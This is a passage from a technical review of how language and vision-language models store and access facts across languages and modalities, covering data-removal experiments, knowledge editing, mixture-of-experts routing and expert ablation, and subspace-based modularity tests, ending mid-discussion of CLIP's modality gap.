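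*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested real facts by removing them from the training data. The researchers started with an English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, along with some English to limit forgetting. They then had the model choose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones for each of 500 facts.

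The table shows accuracy in Persian, in percent. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the same model answered them correctly in English.

| Persian training text | All facts | Known in English | Not known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
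| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

The full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English model. Removing every sentence that named the subjects reduced the gain to 6.4 points. Removing a similar amount of random text did not lower accuracy, so most of the gain depended on Persian sentences about the subjects.

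Some knowledge did transfer from English. With the subjects removed, the model answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't, a difference of 15.5 points. The difference was only 3.4 points in the original English model, so the facts known in English weren't just easier to guess.

Facts also transferred better when their subject appeared often in English. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, transfer was close to the level of the original English model, while for those with between 100,000 and 10 million it reached 46% to 51%. With the full Persian text, accuracy on known facts was 82% for subjects with 1 to 10 million mentions, so exposure to Persian text still mattered.

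Removing every sentence about Einstein also means the model never sees his name in Persian. It then has to recognise him from the spelling alone, so some failures may again come from blocked access. Oji and colleagues inserted neutral Persian sentences containing his name to address this, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that repeated templates may have taught the model a shallow association with the name. A neutral sentence also does little to help the model connect the Persian name with the English one.

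### Helping the model find a fact

If a hint that adds no new facts leads a model to the right answer, the model must already hold the information somewhere. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tests this in five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models have between 30 and 235 billion parameters, making them larger than those in most of the editing and training studies. The questions concern local facts that are likely to appear in only one or a few languages in the training data.

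The first analysis was a regression that compared languages while accounting for the difficulty of the questions and each model's reading ability in the language. Asking in the same script as the fact's source language raised accuracy by 12.1 points on one dataset and 13.3 on another. Once script was taken into account, asking in the source language itself or in a related language did not significantly raise accuracy further. Some of the script effect may come from the questions, because translators can write an unfamiliar name in several ways when the script changes.

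In a more direct test, the researchers started the model's reasoning with the name of the question's main entity in its original language. For a Hindi question about a Serbian monastery, for example, the opening would include the monastery's Serbian name. The control used the same opening words without the name. Across three models, the name raised accuracy by about 2 points when the question and source used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they shared a script.

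Some of the failed questions therefore did not involve missing facts. But the hint closed slightly less than a quarter of the accuracy gap between questions with matching and different scripts, which fell from 6.5 points to 5.0 when averaged over the three models. The remaining gap could reflect facts the models never learned, copies of facts they can't retrieve from a name alone, or other errors in the translated questions.

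The hint also doesn't fully distinguish blocked access from single-route storage, because the original name may let the model use the only route that works. Training the model to handle names better is a more useful test. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples that showed how to consider different spellings and possible origins of a name, without teaching the tested facts. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on one dataset rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. This is consistent with blocked access, because a general improvement in recognising names should then raise accuracy, but the gain is small.

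Changing the language of the reasoning has a larger effect. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B to consider where a fact came from, choose a language, reason in it and translate the answer back. Accuracy rose by 16 points on CLIKE and 15 points on a test of facts local to one language. Reasoning in the question's original language raised it by only 7 and 6 points with the same amount of computation, so extra reasoning can't explain most of the gain.

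This is strong evidence that models fail to use facts they have learned. It doesn't show how many times each fact is stored, because switching languages could give access to the only copy, a better copy or a shared store. On the local facts, models that chose which language to use scored slightly higher than models told to use the source language (53.1% against 51.0%). So at least some facts must be accessible through languages other than the one they mainly appear in.

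A model can also fail to use what it knows even when it has no unfamiliar name to recognise. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had models of about 4 billion parameters play simple games in different languages. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles, a known arithmetic rule gives the best move. Qwen and Ministral models mentioned this rule much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Most of the mentions in those languages came from the few games in which the model switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The rule was evidently stored in the weights, but the models seldom retrieved it when playing in Arabic or Hebrew.

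When a Gemma model played noughts and crosses from German instructions, reasoning in English recovered 89% of the difference between German and English. In a simple form of poker, changing the reasoning language recovered at most 49%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language can affect several stages of a decision. A model may therefore have trouble interpreting a question as well as retrieving stored knowledge.

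### Asking about a picture

The same issue arises with the very low overlap that Fu and colleagues found between text and image neurons in InstructBLIP. A third type of prompt in their comparison casts doubt on their conclusion that the model stores knowledge on separate pathways for the two modalities.

The first prompt named the entity in text, such as "What is the country of origin of the Angora rabbit?" The second showed a photo of the rabbit and referred to it only as the animal in the photo. The third showed the photo and gave the name. If the name gives access to a textual store, the third prompt should share many neurons with the text-only one. Instead, its neurons overlapped by about 0.93 with those for the unnamed photo and almost not at all with those for text alone.

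The presence of an image may therefore explain much of the difference. An image adds input vectors, changes what the attention blocks can read and may alter the general range of activations at the answer. None of this requires a second copy of the fact. The experiment lacks a control with an irrelevant image, such as asking about the Angora rabbit by name while showing a photograph of a chair. If a photograph of a chair shifts the neurons as much as a photograph of the rabbit does, the shift isn't evidence about where the model stores facts about rabbits.

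The separation also varies between models of similar size. The text and image sets had an overlap of about 0.3 in Qwen-VL, compared with 0.02 in InstructBLIP, so the near absence of common neurons in InstructBLIP can't be a general property of multimodal models.

Another weakness is that the neuron score only measures how strongly a neuron promotes the answer word at the last token, but the model may have looked up the fact earlier, at the tokens for the rabbit. Two examples support this concern, because their neurons don't look like records of the facts in question. For the question about the rabbit, the highest-scoring image neuron in InstructBLIP promotes "hole", "golf" and "course". In a failed edit about a bird called a warbler, the main text neuron promotes words such as "war", "Ward" and "Walker", many of which start with the same letters as the answer.

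Fu and colleagues' editing results are a more direct test of the claim about storage. They edited facts using a picture and then asked about them in text alone. The table shows how often, in percent, each model of about 7 billion parameters gave the new answer.

| Model | Editing method | With the picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| InstructBLIP | SERAC | 99.6 | 28.1 |
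| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 86.5 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | SERAC | 99.6 | 26.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | FiNE | 97.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen-VL | SERAC | 99.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 92.3 | 79.8 |

SERAC produces by far the largest failures, but they don't show whether the weights hold one copy of a fact or two, because SERAC doesn't change the original model's weights. It keeps edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide which questions they apply to. If the classifier doesn't match a text question to an edit made with a picture, the model gives its old answer.

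Fine-tuning does change the weights, and its edits nearly always carry over to text. But it also badly disrupted the models' answers to unrelated questions, so it may have changed enough of the network to overwrite several copies of a fact at once. The carry-over therefore doesn't clearly show that a fact is stored only once, either.

FiNE is the most relevant method because it edits selected neurons. Its edits worked less often on text questions, by 18 points in InstructBLIP, 12 in Qwen-VL and 4 in LLaVA, but most still worked. If text questions relied on an entirely separate copy of the fact, changing a few neurons selected with a picture should have had almost no effect on the answers.

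Fu and colleagues' own method, DECODE, edits the text neurons and image neurons in turn. Its intermediate results for LLaVA show that the two sets partly overlap. After only the image neurons were edited, LLaVA gave the new answer to 88.5% of questions with pictures and 63.9% of text-only questions. After only the text neurons were edited, it did so for 25.8% of questions with pictures and 65.9% of text-only questions. The corresponding results for InstructBLIP are less reliable, because those for editing only the image neurons are almost identical to those for editing both sets in the opposite order.

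Editing both sets worked well for both text and pictures, as we would expect whether the model stores two copies of the fact or has two ways of reaching one copy. The weaker transfer from text to pictures may also have a simpler cause, since a model that has learned a new fact about a person named in text still has to recognise that person in a photograph.

*Too Late to Recall* offers an explanation for failures that remain even when the model recognises the picture. It tested 14 vision-language models with 7 to 124 billion parameters, and 11 of them recalled facts less accurately from pictures than their original language models did from text. It then examined three models with large drops in accuracy and two with small ones, testing when each model formed a representation of the entity and which components it used to recall facts about it.

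In the models with large losses, this representation appeared too late. A model might identify the Golden Gate Bridge in its upper layers, after the layers that normally look up facts about the bridge had finished, and it can't send the result back to those earlier layers while producing the same token. In the better models, the representation appeared early enough for the language model's existing recall circuit to use it.

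This supports the blocked-access explanation, since the better models could use existing knowledge when given a picture, without a second copy of it. It also fits the finding that image and text vectors align only in later layers, although when Nikankin and colleagues tried moving image vectors to earlier layers, it helped only a little with facts. Late alignment may matter more in some models than in others. If it is the main problem, asking the model to write the entity's name before answering should help, because the name then passes through all the layers as text.

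### What would separate storage from access

A test of access has to help the model reach the fact without supplying it. The test can copy the vector for "Albert Einstein" from an English run into a Persian run at the position of his name, or into a run with his photograph. The vector must come from a layer where it already identifies Einstein but does not yet contain the place where he died, because copying that would supply the answer. If the model then answers the Persian question with "Princeton", its later layers could already use the stored fact. Repeating the test with a name the model recognises but has no stored facts about would help rule out a chance association.

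Even after a success, the model could still hold a second, unused copy of the fact. To test for duplicates, researchers need facts that the model recalls correctly in both languages. They could erase a fact in English and then ask for it in Persian. Erasing is more informative than adding a new answer because it tests whether the old one survives. Before asking in Persian, they would have to check that the model no longer gave the fact under any English wording, since a backup used only for some English wordings could otherwise be mistaken for a Persian copy.

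A training experiment could then test whether a model fails to recall a fact in Arabic because it has not linked the Arabic name to the English one, or because it stored the fact in a form that can be retrieved only in English. Researchers could teach a model facts about invented companies in English only. For some of the companies, the training text would also state that the English and Arabic names refer to the same company, without repeating the facts. If Arabic accuracy rose only for those companies, the missing link between names would be the main obstacle. If it stayed at chance for them even though the model could translate their names correctly, the facts would be tied to English.

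## Models that route tokens to separate experts

In a dense model, researchers need a score to pick out the neurons that matter for Persian or for photographs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer runs only a few of its experts, or alternative feed-forward blocks, on each token, so researchers can directly log which experts process a French sentence or an image patch. The log doesn't show whether the model would perform worse without those experts.

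### How a router works

At each layer, a router compares the token's vector x with one weight vector per expert. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, write out the computation, which amounts to

g = W x

α_i = e^(g_i) / (the sum of e^(g_j) over the K experts with the highest scores)

output = the sum of α_i f_i(x) over the same K experts

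Here g_i is the score of expert i, f_i(x) is its output, and W holds the experts' weight vectors.

Suppose a layer has four experts, runs the two with the highest scores for each token, and gives a token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 run, and softmax turns their scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer adds 0.73 f_1(x) + 0.27 f_2(x) to the residual stream. If expert 3's score rose to 1.1, expert 3 would completely replace expert 2, so two very similar vectors can be routed to different experts.

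Most of the language studies below use Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 per layer for each token. It has about 31 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them per token.

Routers also have to spread tokens fairly evenly across their experts, which is called load balancing. Developers either add a term to the training loss that penalises uneven use, or give each expert a bias that shifts its score to even out the load. Load balancing can separate tokens for reasons unrelated to their content. For example, if four experts must carry equal loads and 75% of tokens come from images, image tokens must fill three experts' worth of capacity, even if one expert could process them all equally well.

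### Which experts a language uses

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four models the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over the tokens, which gives a distribution over the experts. They then compared each sentence's distribution with that of its English translation, using a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence:

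D = (H(m) − h) / (ln E − h)

H is entropy, m is the average of the two distributions, h is the average of their entropies, and E is the number of experts. D is 0 if both sentences use the experts in the same proportions.

Higher values are harder to interpret. In a layer with four experts, if English uses only expert 1 and French uses only expert 2, D is 0.5. If English uses the four experts 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the time and French uses them 10%, 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, D is 1, even though both languages use every expert. D can therefore rank languages or layers, but it doesn't measure the share of experts that two languages both use.

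In Qwen3, D was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle for every language, as in dense models. The pattern was less regular in the other models. OLMoE, trained for English, showed it clearly only for French and Chinese, and Phi-3.5-MoE routed tokens from every language to the same few experts in its first layer.

The formula may exaggerate the early peak, because its denominator is small where routing is spread widely, as it is in early layers. But Chen and colleagues used the plain divergence on Qwen3 and also found that routing was most similar in the middle layers. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared sets of frequently used experts. Bengali's overlap with English, measured by intersection over union, was 0.12 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle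 and 0.05 in the late ones. For Japanese it was 0.37 in both the early and middle layers and 0.10 in the late ones, so the most consistent difference from English is near the output.

Zheng and colleagues also ranked the experts from all layers together and took the 30 that each language used most. High- and low-resource languages shared almost none of these experts, which they call "routing isolation". However, 30 experts are only 0.5% of the 6,144 in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues found that in the last layers, tokens from any one non-English language tend to go to the same few experts. Those experts are the most likely to top such a ranking, so the measure probably draws mostly on the layers where languages differ most. English and Chinese, both high-resource languages, also had little overlap.

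The ranking of experts also made little difference in training. Zheng and colleagues raised Qwen3's F1 score on Bengali questions from 51.5 to 54.2 by training 128 experts chosen for Bengali, and to 53.5 by training 128 random experts.

Models tend to score higher on Belebele in languages whose middle-layer routing resembles that of English. The correlation between a language's routing divergence from English and its accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 throughout the middle layers in OLMoE, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS. Sharing experts with English could improve accuracy, but more training text in a language could also both improve accuracy and make its routing more like that of English.

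### Blocking a language's experts

Chen and colleagues called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's use across ten languages. To test what these experts do, they stopped the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers of Qwen3, then tested the model on the mathematics problems in MGSM. The table shows accuracy and how consistently the model answered in the language of the question, both in percent.

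| Exclusive experts blocked | Bengali accuracy | Bengali consistency | French accuracy | French consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early layers | 53.6 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle layers | 84.0 | 98.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late layers | 72.4 | 24.8 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

The Bengali results show a double dissociation between understanding a question and choosing the language of the answer. Blocking the early experts lowers accuracy more than blocking the late ones does, but leaves language consistency intact. Blocking the late experts mainly harms consistency. In French, the model solves the problems as well as before but almost never answers in French. Blocking one language's experts lowers accuracy in other languages by at most 1.2 points on average.

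This is some of the clearest causal evidence that reading and writing a language use separate parts of a model, but it comes from only one model. Blocking exclusive experts in the early layers cut Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 6.8% but did little harm to German, Spanish or French. The middle layers contain fewer exclusive experts, so blocking those experts changes less of the network. The small effect of blocking them doesn't rule out language-specific processing in experts that several languages use.

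### Steering routes towards English

If a model has good mathematics experts but uses them too little in Bengali, raising their routing scores should help. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that each model uses much more for English mathematics than for general English text. They then raised those experts' routing scores in the middle layers when the model was working in ten other languages. Average accuracy on MGSM rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS. A similar intervention improved results on medical questions by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

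English mathematics scores fell slightly, so the intervention doesn't seem to help mathematics in every language. Steering just outside the chosen layers made results worse. But the researchers set the layers, strength and selection threshold separately for each model, which makes the size of the gains less certain.

Chen and colleagues used a related method on Qwen3, favouring experts that dominant languages share. Average accuracy on part of PolyMath, another mathematics test, rose by 1.9 points with steering towards English and by 0.7 points with steering towards Chinese. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, which suggests 125 questions per language, so most of the changes amount to one or two questions. Swahili gained 7.2 points from English steering, and the average gain excluding Swahili would be 0.8. The researchers conclude that steering works best between related languages, but German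 gained nothing from English steering and 0.8 points from Chinese steering.

*RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later applied Bandarkar and colleagues' method to three smaller or older models. The average gain over 18 combinations of task and language was only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Training the models to use English-like routing worked better. This training used questions that the models had answered correctly in English but not in the other language, and it gave 2.4 points more than ordinary fine-tuning. Correcting the route only at inference may help little if the experts can't also adapt to the vectors they receive.

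Deng and colleagues also measured how much languages use the same experts for the same task. In each middle layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they chose the eight experts whose use rose most on GSM8K compared with general text. The sets for English, Chinese and Spanish had an average intersection over union of 0.458, which means they shared about five of the eight experts. The English sets for GSM8K and MMLU had a value of 0.054, slightly below the 0.071 expected by chance.

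Task therefore seems to matter more than language in these layers. But solutions to mathematics problems contain digits and equals signs in every language, so part of the overlap may come from shared tokens instead of shared reasoning. Testing problems with the numbers written as words would help separate the two. The experts chosen for one language also only partly suited others. When Deng and colleagues reused the selection made for Chinese to train the model on Arabic and Bengali, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning fell by roughly half.

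### The influence of the random seed

Some specialisation depends on chance events in training. For *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on English and German. They used mutual information to measure how well a token's category predicted the experts it was routed to. The categories were lexical (such as irregular verbs), grammatical (such as regular endings) and syntactic (such as words that link clauses).

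When both languages were present from the start, the peak value was 0.65 for English and 0.11 for German in the same layer. With a different random seed, German had the higher value, 0.21 against 0.08. "Specialisation" here means that the router sorted one language's tokens by category more strongly than the other's, not that the language had its own experts or that the model became better at it.

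Introducing German gradually reduced the difference between the languages to 0.04 and 0.08 in the two runs. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that gradual exposure gives a more balanced result, though the difference in the second run was only 0.13 without it. An untrained router produced about a quarter of the effect in the gradually trained model, because tokens from different categories already have different vectors.

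### Learned and built-in separation by modality

Image and text tokens can share a router, or developers can separate them in advance. LIMoE, a Google model from 2022, used a router to assign tokens from both modalities to the same pool of experts. Mixture-of-Transformers, a design from 2024, gives each modality its own weights, so image and text tokens affect each other only through attention. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) places current designs on a range between these two approaches.

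In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) compared learned routing with fixed routing, which assigns tokens to experts by modality, in models trained on images and text from the start. These models have no separate image encoder and convert image patches to vectors with a single linear layer. Learned routing consistently performed better, and its experts still specialised by modality, most strongly in the first and last layers.

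A learned router can reproduce a fixed division if that helps, and can also let modalities share experts where they need similar processing. Fixed routing prevents this sharing and requires developers to decide how much capacity each modality gets. *SMoES* (2026) likewise describes strict assignment as giving up flexibility for stronger specialisation. Shukor and colleagues trained models that used at most about 4 billion parameters per token, so their comparison of learned and fixed routing may not hold for much larger models.

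Separation may be more useful when developers add images to a finished text model than when they train a model on both modalities from the start, because the finished model already has text abilities to protect. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a finished text model. With one, image tokens in the early and late layers mostly used experts that text seldom used. With conventional fine-tuning, images and text shared more experts and the model became worse at text tasks, perhaps because learning about images overwrote what the shared experts did for text.

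Learned routing doesn't divide inputs strictly by modality, either. *MoEMB* (2026) is a model for comparing texts, pictures and videos. It sent photographs and videos to many of the same experts, but routed document pages, which are also images, differently. The differences in routing between inputs shrank in deeper layers and returned at the last layer. This analysis used only 16 samples from each of 10 categories of test data.

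### Removing the image experts

The number of experts classed as image experts depends on the ratio of image to text tokens in the input. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found 462 experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B whose tokens were at most 5% text. But if an input has 18 image tokens for every text token, even an expert with no preference will receive only 5.3% text tokens.

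Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Lit Up but Not Needed* by weighting the modalities equally. They call an expert vision-exclusive if its share of image routing is more than ten times its share of text routing and also above the share it would get if image tokens were spread evenly across experts. Qwen3-VL has 727 vision-exclusive experts, which receive a quarter of all its image routing. Kimi-VL has 144 and Gemma-4 has 123.

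They then removed experts, either everywhere or only at the positions of image or text tokens. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about images. Negative numbers mean that accuracy rose.

| Experts removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive, everywhere | under 1 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Random, same number | 2.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
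| All routed experts, image positions | 3.0 | 2.0 | 25.5 |
| All routed experts, text positions | 45 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

Removing the vision-exclusive experts hurts performance no more than removing random ones. In Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, removing every routed expert at the image positions lowers scores by only 2 or 3 points on average. Scores for reading text in images fall much further, by about 10 points in Qwen3-VL, 17 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma-4.

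All three models have a separate image encoder, which may do most of the visual processing before the experts receive anything. The result may therefore not apply to models like those of Shukor and colleagues, in which the same layers process raw patches.

The vision-exclusive experts receive detailed parts of the image and produce outputs of normal size, so they aren't idle. They don't seem to be copies of one another, because their outputs are no more alike than those of arbitrary experts. Different experts may be able to replace one another without computing the same thing, or the later layers may not need what they compute.

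The experts that Qwen3-VL needs serve several purposes. Ge and colleagues identified 424 that are among the most used for images but also process text. Removing them everywhere lowered scores on image questions by 31.5 points. Removing them only at image positions lowered scores by 1.0 point, compared with 30.0 at text positions, where the model interprets the question and produces its answer. The removal at text positions also lowered scores on ARC-Easy, a science test with no images, by 22 points. An expert is a whole feed-forward block, so the routing record can't be used to identify which of its neurons serve which purpose.

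### Why tokens go to different experts

Ge and colleagues trace many of the easily removed vision-exclusive experts to load balancing. When they removed the balancing bias from Kimi-VL, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, with no change in the model's behaviour. When they continued training on text alone, the model began routing text tokens to these experts only when load balancing required it, and this neither improved the model's text performance nor harmed its vision performance.

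Load balancing would also explain why Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL have far more image-leaning experts than text-leaning ones, while Gemma-4 has fewer. Gemma-4 turns an image into at most 280 tokens, compared with 1,280 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Kimi-VL, so its images need less capacity. Three models are too few to test this, and load balancing is unlikely to be the only cause. *MoEMB* reports that routing separated by modality during a training stage without a balancing loss, although earlier training could have contributed to the separation.

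Routers can also choose experts based on the tokens themselves instead of their meaning. Bandarkar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that routers assign tokens to experts early in training, often regardless of context. French and Chinese share few tokens, so such a router would separate them even if it had learned nothing about either language. This plausibly explains the separation in the first layers, but not in the middle ones, where different words with the same meaning go to similar experts.

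Ge and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL ASCII art, which is pictures made of typed characters, as text. The model routed this text to its vision-exclusive experts far more often than it did captions of the same objects. The routing didn't change when they shuffled the characters so that they no longer formed a picture, which suggests that it didn't depend on what the characters depicted.

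## Looking for separation in features and subspaces instead of neurons

Neurons and experts are units of a model's design, but the model's functions may not be separated by neuron or expert. Researchers can also look for separation in directions of the activation space, or in subspaces spanned by several directions. There are far more directions and subspaces than neurons, so a real separation is easier to find, but it is also easier to produce a false one by overfitting.

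### Two neurons, two quantities

Suppose a network uses a quantity a for one task and b for another, and stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b) / √2

n₂ = (a − b) / √2

Later layers can recover both a and b, because a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/√2. But each neuron responds to both quantities, so removing either neuron distorts the recovered values of both. For example, if a is 3 and b is 1, then n₁ is 2.83 and n₂ is 1.41. Setting n₁ to zero makes the later layers compute a as 1 and b as −1, while setting n₂ to zero makes them compute both as 2.

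The direction (1, 1)/√2, however, carries only a. Removing the part of the activations along it changes the neurons' values to 0.71 and −0.71, so the later layers compute a as 0 and b as 1. Removing the part along (1, −1)/√2 instead erases b and leaves a at 3. The two directions therefore show a perfect double dissociation, which no test of single neurons would reveal.

Rotating the axes isn't always enough. If the activations are a × (1, 0) + b × (0.6, 0.8), the two directions are 53 degrees apart. Rotated axes stay at right angles to each other, so they can't line up with both directions. A linear map that also skews the space can align the axes with both.

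### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turn these cases into a test. They multiply a layer's activation vector h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

Q h = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The block z_A is meant for function A, z_B for function B and the residual block z_res for everything else. The level of modularity depends on what Q has to do to separate the functions:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so it works only if the functions already use separate units.
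- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew it, up to a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch.

They applied the test to small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their activations from one step to the next. They trained Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

loss(f_A(z_A), y_A) + loss(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ × penalty

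Here y_A and y_B are the correct answers, and the penalty keeps Q within its level. Training pushes each block to hold enough information for its own task, but doesn't stop z_A from also holding what task B needs. Ablation therefore remains a real test. Saha and colleagues set one block to zero at every step, converted the activations back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They summarised the damage on new trials in a double dissociation index:

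index = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

One set of networks judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, and got 87.2% of trials right on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing scores 50%, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here. The general linear map produced this result, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

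These networks also show that a direction can carry information without being needed. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and it accounted for 77% of the signal's variance. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

The main experiment used networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared the task of pointing away from a stimulus with the task of picking the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, which is close to zero for negative inputs and rises almost linearly for positive ones. Others used tanh, which maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. The table gives the index.

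| What the researchers removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a trained search over permutations reached only 0.08. Anyone who tested neurons alone would have concluded that these networks have no modules for the two tasks.

The result covers one favourable pair of tasks, which Saha and colleagues chose because they have no computation in common. The 0.47 is the best value among all the subspace sizes and stretch limits they tried. Swish, the activation function in most recent language models, is closer in shape to softplus than to tanh, so specialisation may be easier to see in those models' feed-forward neurons than it was in the tanh units.

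### Retrieval in place of ablation

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". They never removed a subspace from either kind of model while it was running, so their experiments on those models don't support that wording. They name such tests as a next step.

They trained Q on pairs of inputs. For vision, one pair showed the same scene in two artistic styles and another showed two scenes in the same style. For language, they paired sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words. They then checked which inputs lay closest together in each subspace.

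With a linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, matched its style 16.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar progression, but in ResNets, an older family of vision models, the ratios stayed below 1.5 with all three maps.

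These ratios show that a linear map can separate style from content in the models' activations. They don't show that the models need the two subspaces for different things, and the motion direction is a reason not to assume they do. The failure of permutations in the transformers is only weak evidence about whether feed-forward neurons specialise, because the units tested were coordinates of a late layer's output, averaged over the input, and not neurons inside feed-forward blocks.

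### Could the map create the separation?

A linear map on 256 units has 65,536 parameters, so training it might separate two functions that the network itself doesn't keep separate.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same stretch factors as the trained ones had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. These controls rule out that any flexible map would score highly, but they are fairly easy to pass, since shuffled answers give a map nothing to learn that would carry over to new trials.

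Real tasks that overlap are a harder test. When two tasks differed only by an added delay, the index never exceeded 0.052 in the softplus networks and was 0.000 in the tanh networks under all settings. Two tasks that shared their core computation gave almost the same result. In both cases, the map failed to separate the tasks even though training used the correct answers, which could have forced a separation.

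These failures also help address another worry, that a subspace could produce a dissociation merely by carrying the signal the networks receive to identify the current task. Every task has its own signal, including the overlapping ones, so the signal alone can't be enough to produce a dissociation.

The controls do not establish whether the subspaces are unique. Small networks can contain several circuits that each do the same job, and a different map might divide the same network differently but equally well.

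### What a test of languages would need

Saha and colleagues didn't test languages or modalities, and their objective would have to change before it could be used for either. Suppose z_F must be sufficient to predict French text and z_C to predict Chinese text. If the model uses a common representation of meaning for both languages, both blocks need that representation, but they can't overlap. The map would have the same problem as with the overlapping tasks, and we couldn't tell from a low index that each language also has some parts of its own.

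One solution is to let each readout also use the residual block, so that French depends on z_F and z_res, and Chinese on z_C and z_res. If the two languages share processing, removing z_res would then damage both. Removing the residual in the motion and colour networks similarly lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The residual would need a size limit, because otherwise training could put everything there.

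Training the map on pairs of sentences, with a French sentence paired with its Chinese translation and with other French sentences, would teach it to separate meaning from language. Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment already suggests that this is possible. But this training wouldn't show whether the model has separate machinery for French and Chinese.

The final step would be to remove each block from the running model and measure the damage on new text in both languages. A residual stream 4,096 numbers wide needs a map with 16.8 million entries, so false separations are a greater risk than in a network of 256 units. As a control, researchers could split French text randomly into two halves and train a map to separate them. If the map separated them, the method would be creating modules rather than finding them. To compare subspaces with neurons fairly, researchers would also have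 to run the analysis at all three levels on the activations inside the feed-forward layers.

For pictures and text there is a further complication, which studies of CLIP and similar models have examined in detail.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text encoders share only the space of their output vectors, or embeddings. Training pulls matching images and captions together in this space, but the two groups of embeddings still occupy separate narrow cones. Liang and colleagues described this modality gap in 2022.

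A gap need not interfere with matching. Suppose a picture's embedding is its content x plus an offset m_I that all pictures have, and a caption's is its content t plus an offset m_T. Their similarity is

(x + m_I) · (t + m_T) = x · t + x · m_T + m_I · t + m_I · m_T

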